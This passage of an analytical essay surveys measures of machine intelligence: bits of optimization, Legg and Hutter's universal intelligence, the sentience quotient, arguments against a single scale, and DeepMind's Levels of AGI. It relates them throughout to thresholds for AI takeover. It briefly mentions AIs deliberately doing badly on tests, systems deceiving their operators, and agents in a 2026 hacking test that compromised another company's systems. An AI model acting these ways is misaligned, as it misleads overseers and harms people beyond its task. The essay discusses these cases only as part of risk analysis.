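The number also measures how surprising an outcome would be if nothing had steered towards it. People can get a high number by inventing a preference after the event, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses is worth 30 bits if somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore accepts an explanation that involves a mind only if stating the mind's goals and power shortens the whole description of what happens. One commenter added that a low score can be evidence against a mind. If any mind that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work, even though an outcome that good would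 happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Outcomes and resources

The figure of 13.3 bits comes from treating all 10,000 combinations as equally likely. An observer who distinguishes only two outcomes, open and shut, gets one bit for the same theft. A third observer might compare the thief with people who guess, and would get 3.3 bits if the combination is 1234 and one guess in ten is 1234. All three figures fit the definition. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, deals with this ambiguity by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

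For the world as a whole, there is no agreed list of possible futures, and nobody knows how likely each would be without a given AI. A takeover would score about 10 bits if it made up one in a thousand of the futures on one list, and about 332 bits if it made up one in 10^100 on another.

Yudkowsky says that people's own abilities distort how they count bits. A solution that a person finds obvious seems likely, and therefore unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He also notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, but the program had to find good moves in every game. If each game took 50 bits, a hundred games would total 5,000 bits, though a human observer might give no more credit for all hundred games than for writing the program.

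Each problem also sets a maximum score. The lock's maximum is 13.3 bits, so a superintelligence could score no higher than a lucky thief. Another commenter observed that intelligence doesn't help with a fair roulette wheel, helps a little in blackjack and helps a great deal in chess.

The number also does not depend on the resources the agent used. A thief who tries every combination, at five seconds each, will open the lock within 14 hours and also get 13.3 bits. In the comments, one reader asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when somebody buys a phone instead of designing one. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the bits an agent achieves in one field. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means getting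 good results in many fields without using too many resources.

Dividing the bits by the resources used would account for efficiency, but bits rise only with the logarithm of effort, so the ratio falls as effort increases. An agent that draws 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically land in the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits. With a million draws, it will get about 20. Both agents use the same crude method, but the second gets 500 times fewer bits per draw. The division would also require converting time, money, energy and computation into a single unit.

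Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems. He offered the idea as a standard that practical methods could approach. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* thought the idea had little practical use and preferred a test by Shane Legg, who had helped to develop a different definition.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure of intelligence because an IQ-style score compares each machine with a population, and new technology would keep changing that population. Some machines might also perform many orders of magnitude better than others. Legg and Hutter drew on a collection of experts' definitions to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this definition into a formula.

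In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. An agent that keeps count of the heads can do better if the coins are heavily biased.

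The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

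Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

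Suppose there are only three environments, Switch, Slide and chess. In Switch, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In Slide, it can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one on the way down. The complexities and expected rewards below are invented.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Short-sighted learner | Planner |
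|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 12 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.0002 | 0.119 | 0.141 |

The chess program is perfect at the hardest task but scores far below two agents that cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter rank similar agents in the same order, with Deep Blue at the bottom, and they consider this ranking a strength because they want to measure general ability.

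AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To find K for an environment, someone would have to show that no program shorter than the one they have also describes it. Some shorter programs never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them, so the search might never end. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare theirs with the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no pattern of any kind, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed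 them all.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translation program. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

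In the toy example, a machine with the rules of chess built in might describe chess in 1 bit, Switch in 8 and Slide in 10. The chess program, previously last by a wide margin, would then come first with a score of 0.5, more than 100 times the planner's score of about 0.004.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They found that natural choices of machine made little difference to the order of simple agents, and they expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure would be biased without restrictions on the choice of machine.

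Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe the problem can be. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever, and they give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that happens to choose heaven then scores above 0.999, and every agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

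Leike and Hutter also prove that every version of AIXI scores almost zero on some reference machine on which other agents score almost 1. Any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets close to the highest possible score on some machine. They conclude that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

A bad choice of machine does less harm to a system that only predicts, because each mistake gives it evidence and the number of extra mistakes is limited. An agent that acts may never get that evidence. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from a routine in any way leads to hell, it will follow the routine as long as the rewards are tolerable, and so never find out that it was wrong. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that for this reason AIXI cannot have a guarantee like the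 one for Kolmogorov complexity.

The best defence is that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural and still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily machines imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another proposal would allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the limit on translator length would have to be strict. Leike and Hutter built a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum. That machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, although translating in the other direction takes more.

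Giving every possible problem equal weight would not help, because all agents would then do equally well. Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and Hibbard proved one for a finite version of the measure. Legg and Hutter reply that such theorems don't apply to their formula because its weights are unequal. They are right, but the ranking then comes from the weights, and some critics deny that any neutral weighting of tasks exists. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

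### Universal intelligence and danger

Even with an agreed machine, the score would be a poor guide to danger, because a takeover would happen in one particular environment. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents built with knowledge of the Earth can do better here than AIXI, which has to learn everything from scratch. Google's self-driving system would be a safer driver than AIXI, though it would do worse in environments that had nothing to do with driving. An AI that was superb at designing weapons but useless at everything else would likewise score very low.

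The measure also has no score for human ability, so nobody can use it to say how far above people a system is. Legg and Hutter suspect that people would do well in very simple environments, but because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they suggest that some learning algorithms might do nearly as well.

Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for computing resources either. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would also rate an impossibly large table of stored answers as highly as any other agent that performed equally well. Unlike opponents in a real conflict, the environment in their framework waits for the agent to move, so an agent that needs a century for each decision can score as well as one that needs a second.

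### Practical tests

The C-Test, which Legg and Hutter discuss as a relative of their measure, avoids some of these problems. Test-takers supply the missing letters in sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that runs forwards through every second letter. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts a program's running time and can therefore be calculated. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the others, so the choice of machine matters less. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it only requires them to recognise patterns, and Legg and Hutter think a test of intelligence should require action.

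For environments that respond to the agent, they suggested generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and combining its scores. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test. They note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", which means that an estimate can get closer to the true value with more computation but never reach it.

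If the testers choose programs in proportion to their weight, a particular environment with a 50-bit description will come up about once in 10^15 draws. A simulation of governments, armies and markets would need far more than 50 bits. The test can compare learning algorithms on small artificial problems, but it will almost never include anything like the situation in which a takeover would occur.

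### The sentience quotient

Robert Freitas took a physical approach in an article about alien minds for a science fiction magazine. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, defined the sentience quotient (SQ) as

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

where I is the number of bits a brain can process per second and M is its mass in kilograms. A human neuron weighs about 10^−10 kg and handles at least 1,000 bits per second, which gives people an SQ of about 13.

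| System | SQ |
|---|---|
| One neuron with the mass of the universe, processing one bit in the age of the universe | −70 |
| Venus flytrap | 1 |
| Apple II home computer | 5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 9 |
| Human | 13 |
| Computer made of superconducting switches | 23 |
| Limit set by quantum mechanics | 50 |

Unlike universal intelligence, SQ is easy to estimate, but it measures processing per kilogram, so doubling the size of a brain doesn't change its SQ. Honeybees have roughly the same SQ as people because their neurons are about as efficient. Freitas said that SQ describes only a brain's potential, and that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid.

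### Human ability as a limit

None of these measures stops at the level of the best human. The physical limit in Freitas's table is 37 orders of magnitude above the human brain, though only in processing per kilogram. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no theorem that limited the universal intelligence of computable agents. They pointed out that finding a limit for machines that people could exceed would prove that human thought included something no computer could reproduce.

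Leike and Hutter later proved that, on any fixed reference machine, computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The proof uses an agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for a long initial period and can then do anything, because later rewards count for very little. Such a table would be far too large to build, so the proof does not establish how close a practical machine could come. Chess programs are better evidence that real machines can surpass the best humans, though only at one task. Someone who thinks AI will stall near the human level needs a reason from engineering, such as a shortage of computing power or training data, or from the tasks themselves, such as the limit that perfect play sets on chess ratings.

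## The view that machine intelligence has no single scale

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent's intelligence as one number, but that number depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that every attempt to put intelligence on a single scale rests on a similarly arbitrary choice. If they are right, nobody can say how intelligent a dangerous AI would have to be without specifying the tasks it would have to do, just as how athletic someone must be to win a medal depends on the sport.

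### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a line from less to more intelligent. "Narrow" AI, such as a chess program, is below people on this line, AGI is level with them, and superintelligence is above them. They find the model in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that narrow AI would broaden until it became humanlike, and in Bostrom's ranking of levels from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. They add that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs an intelligence axis, and that without a linear ordering, whatever rises exponentially on the graph cannot be intelligence.

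The chess program plays better than any person but ranks below all of them on this line because it can do nothing else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned that placement in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). She described it as a common fallacy about AI to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is on a continuum with a human being's. If the two are different in kind, better chess programs are not a step towards human-level AI.

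The argument for an intelligence explosion may not depend on intelligence having a single scale. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* thought the argument would still work, and be only "slightly weaker", if intelligence were a bundle of separate capacities. Chan and colleagues' model of automated research, for example, has no variable for intelligence.

### Human level as a benchmark

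Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe "human-level intelligence" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it after machines meet it. Chess, for example, seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. This is a fair complaint about how people talk, but a definition with fixed tests, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, would not shift.

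The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* raises the same difficulty, since even people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks count and which humans to use for comparison.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that choosing humans as the standard is unprincipled. They ask why the standard is not apes, which presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Measuring by human ability favours what people find easy, such as learning a language, over what they do badly, such as keeping many things in mind at once. People also succeed only in a small range of environments, and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea. A dolphin that blamed them for poor echolocation would be as unfair as a person who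 called a language model stupid for failing in a desert without electricity.

This is a persuasive objection to calling human abilities "general". It is a weaker objection to using those abilities to judge how dangerous an AI is, because an AI attempting a takeover would be competing with people, on Earth, for things that people now control.

### Arbitrary weights and partial orderings

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is about how to combine abilities into a single score. They imagine somebody who lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one, scores a system on all of them and calculates a total, perhaps with a penalty for severe incompetence. This method, Model X, might give the system an intelligence level of 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave a very different result.

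The invented scores below show how this can happen.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Dexterity | Total with weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent | Total with weights of 20, 20 and 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 60 | 90 | 53 | 74 |
| Chatbot | 95 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 38 |
| Newer chatbot | 98 | 90 | 10 | 86 | 44 |

The person ranks last under the first set of weights and first under the second. Someone who designs office software would choose weights like the first set, and someone who runs a building site would choose weights like the second. Neither choice is a mistake, so the question of whether the chatbot is smarter than the person has no answer in this case.

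But the newer chatbot beats the older one under any set of weights, because it is better at all three abilities. What mathematicians call a partial ordering ranks one system above another when the first is at least as good at everything and better at something, and it leaves all other pairs unranked. The argument about Model X and Model Y does not count against a partial ordering, because a partial ordering uses no weights.

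Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If different plausible measures can rank systems the same way on narrowness, they can also do so on capability.

Real systems are seldom better at literally everything. Suppose a system leads a rival by a margin d on every ability except one, on which it trails by D, and let w be the share of the total weight that this one ability receives. The system still has the higher total if

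w < d / (d + D)

A system that leads by 10 points on every ability except one, and trails by 40 on that one, scores higher overall for anyone who gives the exception less than a fifth of the weight. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same reasoning in their example of the sister with two thousand better skills. The reasoning fails if the overall score depends mainly on the weakest ability, because one severe weakness can then outweigh any number of strengths.

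Partial orderings are also of little use when abilities vary independently. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of n unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them leads on all n is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. Dividing abilities more finely therefore leaves fewer pairs of systems that can be ranked. How often a partial ordering is useful depends on how far AI abilities rise together, which has to be measured.

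### Whether there is a general ability to measure

The choice of weights would matter less if a single measurable factor explained performance in many areas. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a factor exists. Human vision, for example, requires very complex processing, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. A definition of general intelligence that left out vision would ignore a large part of most people's mental lives and much of what AI researchers have tried to build.

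They also draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several specific intelligences and rejected the idea that the mind is an all-purpose mechanism. This is the weakest part of their case, because they say Gardner observed poor correlations among different intellectual skills, and the correlations behind g are evidence against that. Their comparison of species is stronger, since each species' abilities suit its way of life.

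The commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggested how both could be true. Humans have a general factor largely because their brains all have about the same architecture. AI systems have many architectures, so the commenter did not expect them to share a general factor, except for the raw amount of computation behind them. The commenter rightly called this exception "a huge caveat", because developers use more computation for each new generation of models.

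### Savant systems and strange errors

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In "The Global Brain Argument", she describes "savant" systems, which greatly exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. She includes chatbots, which are much more flexible than a chess program but would have to be made worse at many things to perform like a normal human. People who expect an AI that acts just like them to arrive before a superintelligence could therefore be caught off guard, because such a humanlike AI might never appear.

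Chilson and Schwitzgebel share this worry. They prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to the idea of savants, and they contrast it with the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. They also point out that Schneider's warning would hold even if intelligence did fall on a single scale, because an AI could pass the human level on that scale without its abilities ever resembling a person's.

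A mind that works differently should also make different mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody treats that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

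The two philosophers conclude, against sceptics, that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere and, against enthusiasts, that a high score on an IQ test does not show broad ability. The point about IQ tests agrees with Sühr and colleagues' objection to scoring machines on human tests.

A model that fails a child's puzzle may still be able to find security holes in a bank's software, so failures on easy tasks can mislead someone judging how dangerous it is. Such failures would matter in a conflict, however, because people who discovered a blind spot could exploit it.

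Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, so they think savant-like systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people in virtually every field. Even if they are right, this is only mildly reassuring, because people might keep their lead in skills such as recognising household objects or tying shoelaces, which would not decide a struggle for control.

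### The expectation of recognisable thresholds

*There is no IQ for AI*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that many people who work on AI plan as if it had an IQ, though almost nobody would say that it does. They expect AI to pass recognisable thresholds in order as it improves. As evidence, the post points to well-known graphs of AI progress and questions what their axes measure. The axes could measure the size of the largest models, the growth of the economy or the ability to deceive people, but the post argues that the people who drew the graphs had none of these in mind.

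According to the post, there is no IQ test for AI. Such a test would let experts settle how intelligent AI is, but in 2023 they were still arguing about whether it had reached the level of a dog, a person or a junior programmer. The many IQ tests people have since given models haven't settled the question, because the scores vary too much with the format of the puzzles.

The post also argues that AI has no general factor, because its capabilities "have always come in the wrong order". People once considered chess and logic the height of intelligence, and later art and language. AI became good at all of these while still failing at things people find easy. Image generators produced near-photographic pictures of people with too many fingers, and the best language model could write an essay but could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous". These examples are from 2023 and do not show what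 current systems can do, but the broader claim that people have repeatedly guessed the order wrongly does not depend on them.

One commenter replied that the post applied different standards to human IQ and AI. Under the standard for human IQ, success in a few fields only has to give some information about a person's likely success in others, while under the standard for AI, a general factor has to predict which new abilities will appear. By the first standard, AI might well have a general factor. GPT-4 was better than earlier models at many tasks at once, and the commenter thought the post's description of researchers discovering several new abilities as they moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3 looked like evidence of correlation.

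A loose correlation can support useful predictions. Suppose that scores on two tasks follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, and that a system scores two standard deviations above the average for AI systems on the first task. Its expected score on the second is one standard deviation above average. Its chance of being above average on the second task is 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the first result were unknown.

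It is less useful for finding danger. If the second task becomes dangerous at three standard deviations above average, about one system in 740 reaches that level. Among systems with the good score on the first task, about one in 95 does. The risk is about eight times as high, but anyone who wanted to know whether a particular system was dangerous would still have to test it on the second task.

Even a strong correlation between abilities would not let anyone predict the order in which new ones appear. Another commenter agreed with the post on this, despite strongly expecting the abilities of language models to be correlated. The post also notes that developers increasingly add abilities by training a finished model further or connecting it to outside tools, so a score for the model alone may reveal little about what people can do with it.

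### Different political conclusions

The post's author thinks the belief in thresholds has done political harm. According to the post, people at AI companies tell a story in which AI improves along a visible path until it causes a frightening but limited accident, a "warning shot". Governments then find it easier to cooperate, and researchers solve the remaining problems with help from AIs that are not yet smarter than people. Anyone who believes this can argue against stopping now, since a pause would delay the accident that is supposed to make people take the danger seriously. Meanwhile, people get used to each new development. The post's example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who wanted protection from being replaced by AI. The author thinks AI safety researchers would have called such a strike a very big event five years earlier, but it changed little when it came.

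Some readers did not think this account described them. One wrote that few people on LessWrong assumed that the progress of capabilities would be obvious or that warning shots were likely. Another, who was working on tests for particular tasks, such as persuasion or work on biological weapons, asked what would go wrong if researchers simply built good tests of this kind. This reader suggested that AIs might deliberately do badly, that they might pass every important threshold at the same time, or that people might move a threshold after seeing it crossed. The reader considered all of these problems surmountable or fairly unlikely.

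People who don't believe in a general scale can also delay action, since they have just as much to wait for in a list of separate thresholds. Some who reject the scale see no need for action. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions, and that the fear of a superhuman AI takeover resembles a religious belief. The LessWrong post starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that humanity may get no warning before a disaster.

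### Earlier versions of the objection

Kelly complained that people imagine intelligence as loudness, which can always be turned up. He wrote that if intelligence had one dimension, scientists should be able to rank animals such as the squirrel, octopus and gorilla by it, but they have no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do.

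The example is evidence against a ladder of intelligence, but the squirrel's memory does not prevent people from cutting down its tree. Humans decide what happens to all eight of these animals, even though they are not better than all of them at every mental task.

Kelly also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialized one. He predicted that AIs would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compared this to physical work, where machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the person does.

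The trade-off is real for a fixed budget, but a system with a hundred times the resources of another could be better at two different tasks, even if dropping one would make it better still at the other. Kelly's comparison also suggests that his prediction might not matter much. An army with tanks, aircraft and lorries can defeat one without them, although no single vehicle does everything a soldier does. A collection of specialised AIs could be similarly dangerous if one person or program directed it.

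In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a growing set of services that each do particular tasks, including the tasks involved in developing better AI. He questioned the assumption that it would be one all-purpose agent. If he is right, there may be no individual mind to score. We could still ask what the services can do together, but the answer would depend on who can combine them.

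### LeCun, Hassabis and general intelligence

In December 2025 two leaders of AI research argued publicly about this view. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised. Humans are terrible at chess, for example, he said, because they cannot remember enough positions to search through them as a computer does.

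Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He called an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought human brains and large AI models both came close to this. He found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

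LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if the brain could in theory compute anything. Even Magnus Carlsen, they wrote, is good at chess only by human standards. They argued that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do.

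The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that people cannot do everything but can learn a great deal. They disagree about whether to call this "general" intelligence. The answer has little bearing on how dangerous an AI could be. If humans are specialists, they still came to dominate the planet, and a specialised AI might do so too. LeCun and his co-authors themselves say that AI does not have to be general to be powerful.

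*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes replacing AGI with an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. But one system might learn a new language in an hour and surgery in a year, and another might do the reverse. Which one learns faster overall still depends on how much each skill counts, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

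The paper also argues that an AI that can both fold laundry and predict protein structures is very unlikely to predict them as well as a system built only for that, unless it contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. This exception matters because an AI with access to a protein-folding program or a chess engine can use it much as a person would. If capability includes the tools a system would have when deployed, many gaps in the model's own abilities disappear.

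### Which mappings fail and which survive

The case against a single scale is strongest for a takeover threshold. Suppose that abilities are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and that an AI could take over with either at least 9 in engineering and 3 in strategy, or at least 4 in engineering and 8 in strategy.

| System | Engineering | Strategy | Average | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
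| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | No |

System C has the highest average but is the only safe one, so no threshold on the average would classify all three correctly. Changing the weights would not help, because C lies above the straight line between A and B.

The average is still informative here. Under these rules, every system with an average below 6 is safe and every system with an average above 7.5 is dangerous, so only the band between them is uncertain. If real AIs tended to be about equally strong in every ability, few of the dangerous ones would be like A or B, and the average would be a better guide. With many abilities and very uneven systems, the band could cover most of the scale.

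The partial ordering also holds in this example. Any system at least as good as A at both abilities could take over too, given the same resources and opponents. A boundary therefore separates dangerous systems from the rest, but it depends on many abilities and cannot be given as a single value on one scale.

| Claim | Effect of the objection |
|---|---|
| Takeover becomes possible at an IQ of 250 | Fails, since systems with equal totals can differ in how dangerous they are |
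| AI will become humanlike before it becomes superhuman | Fails, since an AI can be far above people at some tasks before it matches them at others |
| A model with a high IQ score has the other abilities of a person with that score | Fails, unless the same abilities go together in AI models |
| A new model is more capable than an old one | Survives if the new model is better at nearly everything and has no crucial gap |
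| A model has a certain level of skill at chess, hacking or persuasion | Survives, because it concerns one ability |
| An AI exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains | Survives, because it compares abilities one by one, though people must agree on a list of domains |
| A model that does well on many tests is more likely to do well on a new one | Survives as far as the abilities correlate |

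Each ability can have its own scale, even for very alien minds. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which examines what "alien" might mean when applied to AI, observes that researchers can treat a system as radically non-human and still compare it with people at reasoning, planning or scientific work. Each of these abilities combines smaller skills, so test designers have to decide what a test of planning, for example, should contain. This is easier when the test has a definite purpose, such as finding out whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

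## Levels and danger thresholds used by AI laboratories

AI developers already test their systems for specific purposes, and they report many of the results as levels instead of a single score. Some levels describe general performance, from about as good as an unskilled person to better than anyone. Others are capability thresholds, each for one danger, such as help with biological weapons. A level is less precise than a number, but a developer can write down in advance what a system must do to reach it and how people should respond when it does.

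### Levels of AGI

The best-known general levels come from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two properties. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
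|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

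A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it can be much better at some of them. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore Emerging overall. Their rating is out of date, at least for mathematics, because two AI systems earned perfect Olympiad scores in 2026.

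The levels help people who define AGI differently to compare their claims. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues match this standard to the Exceptional level. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI meant something at the Emerging level, three levels lower.

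Autonomy has a separate set of levels. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work, and at level 5 it acts as an agent on its own. Better performance makes the higher levels practical, but people still choose how much autonomy to allow. For example, someone could use a superintelligence only to check spelling.

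Below the Expert level, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from what people do with AI. At the Expert level, they expect job losses and economic disruption. Concerns about existential risk mostly begin at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. They also think fully autonomous agents would probably need to be at one of those two levels.

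Events have not followed this order. In 2026, agents taking a test of hacking skills compromised another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody had shown that these agents were above the 99th percentile at most cognitive tasks. A system's overall level does not show which of its abilities are strong. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem, warning that an AI could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

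### What a 99th-percentile test would require

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test for their levels, and a good one would be hard to build. One difficulty is deciding who counts as skilled. For writing in English, they would include only adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Suppose one adult in ten has a certain skill, and everyone without it does worse. Reaching the 99th percentile of skilled adults then means matching the best one in 1,000 of all adults. If only one adult in 1,000 has the skill, it means matching the best one in 100,000. The same level can therefore be far more demanding on one task than on another.

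Testers would also need a lot of people. If a system is exactly at the 99th percentile, the chance that it beats everyone in a random sample of n skilled adults is

chance of beating all n = 0.99^n

A system exactly at the 99th percentile has a 37 per cent chance of outperforming every person in a random sample of 100, so such a result is weak evidence that a system is above that percentile. Testers would need 299 people to bring the chance below 5 per cent. For a system at the 90th percentile, 29 people would be enough. Testers would have to recruit a new group for every task, and its members would have to try hard.

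Testing a system against a sample of people cannot establish that it is better than all humans. A system that beat 299 people chosen at random from those with a skill might still lose to 1% of them, which is 100,000 people if 10 million have the skill. Chess mostly avoids this problem because its ratings already identify the best players, but few other activities have similar ratings.

The questions also have to be hard enough. If a tenth of skilled adults get full marks, then full marks only show that a system is in the top tenth.

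A system's level also depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks but falls below the median on the other 40. It is an Exceptional AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even a Competent one if "most" means 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though below 100 per cent, but do not set a figure.

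### DeepMind's later definitions

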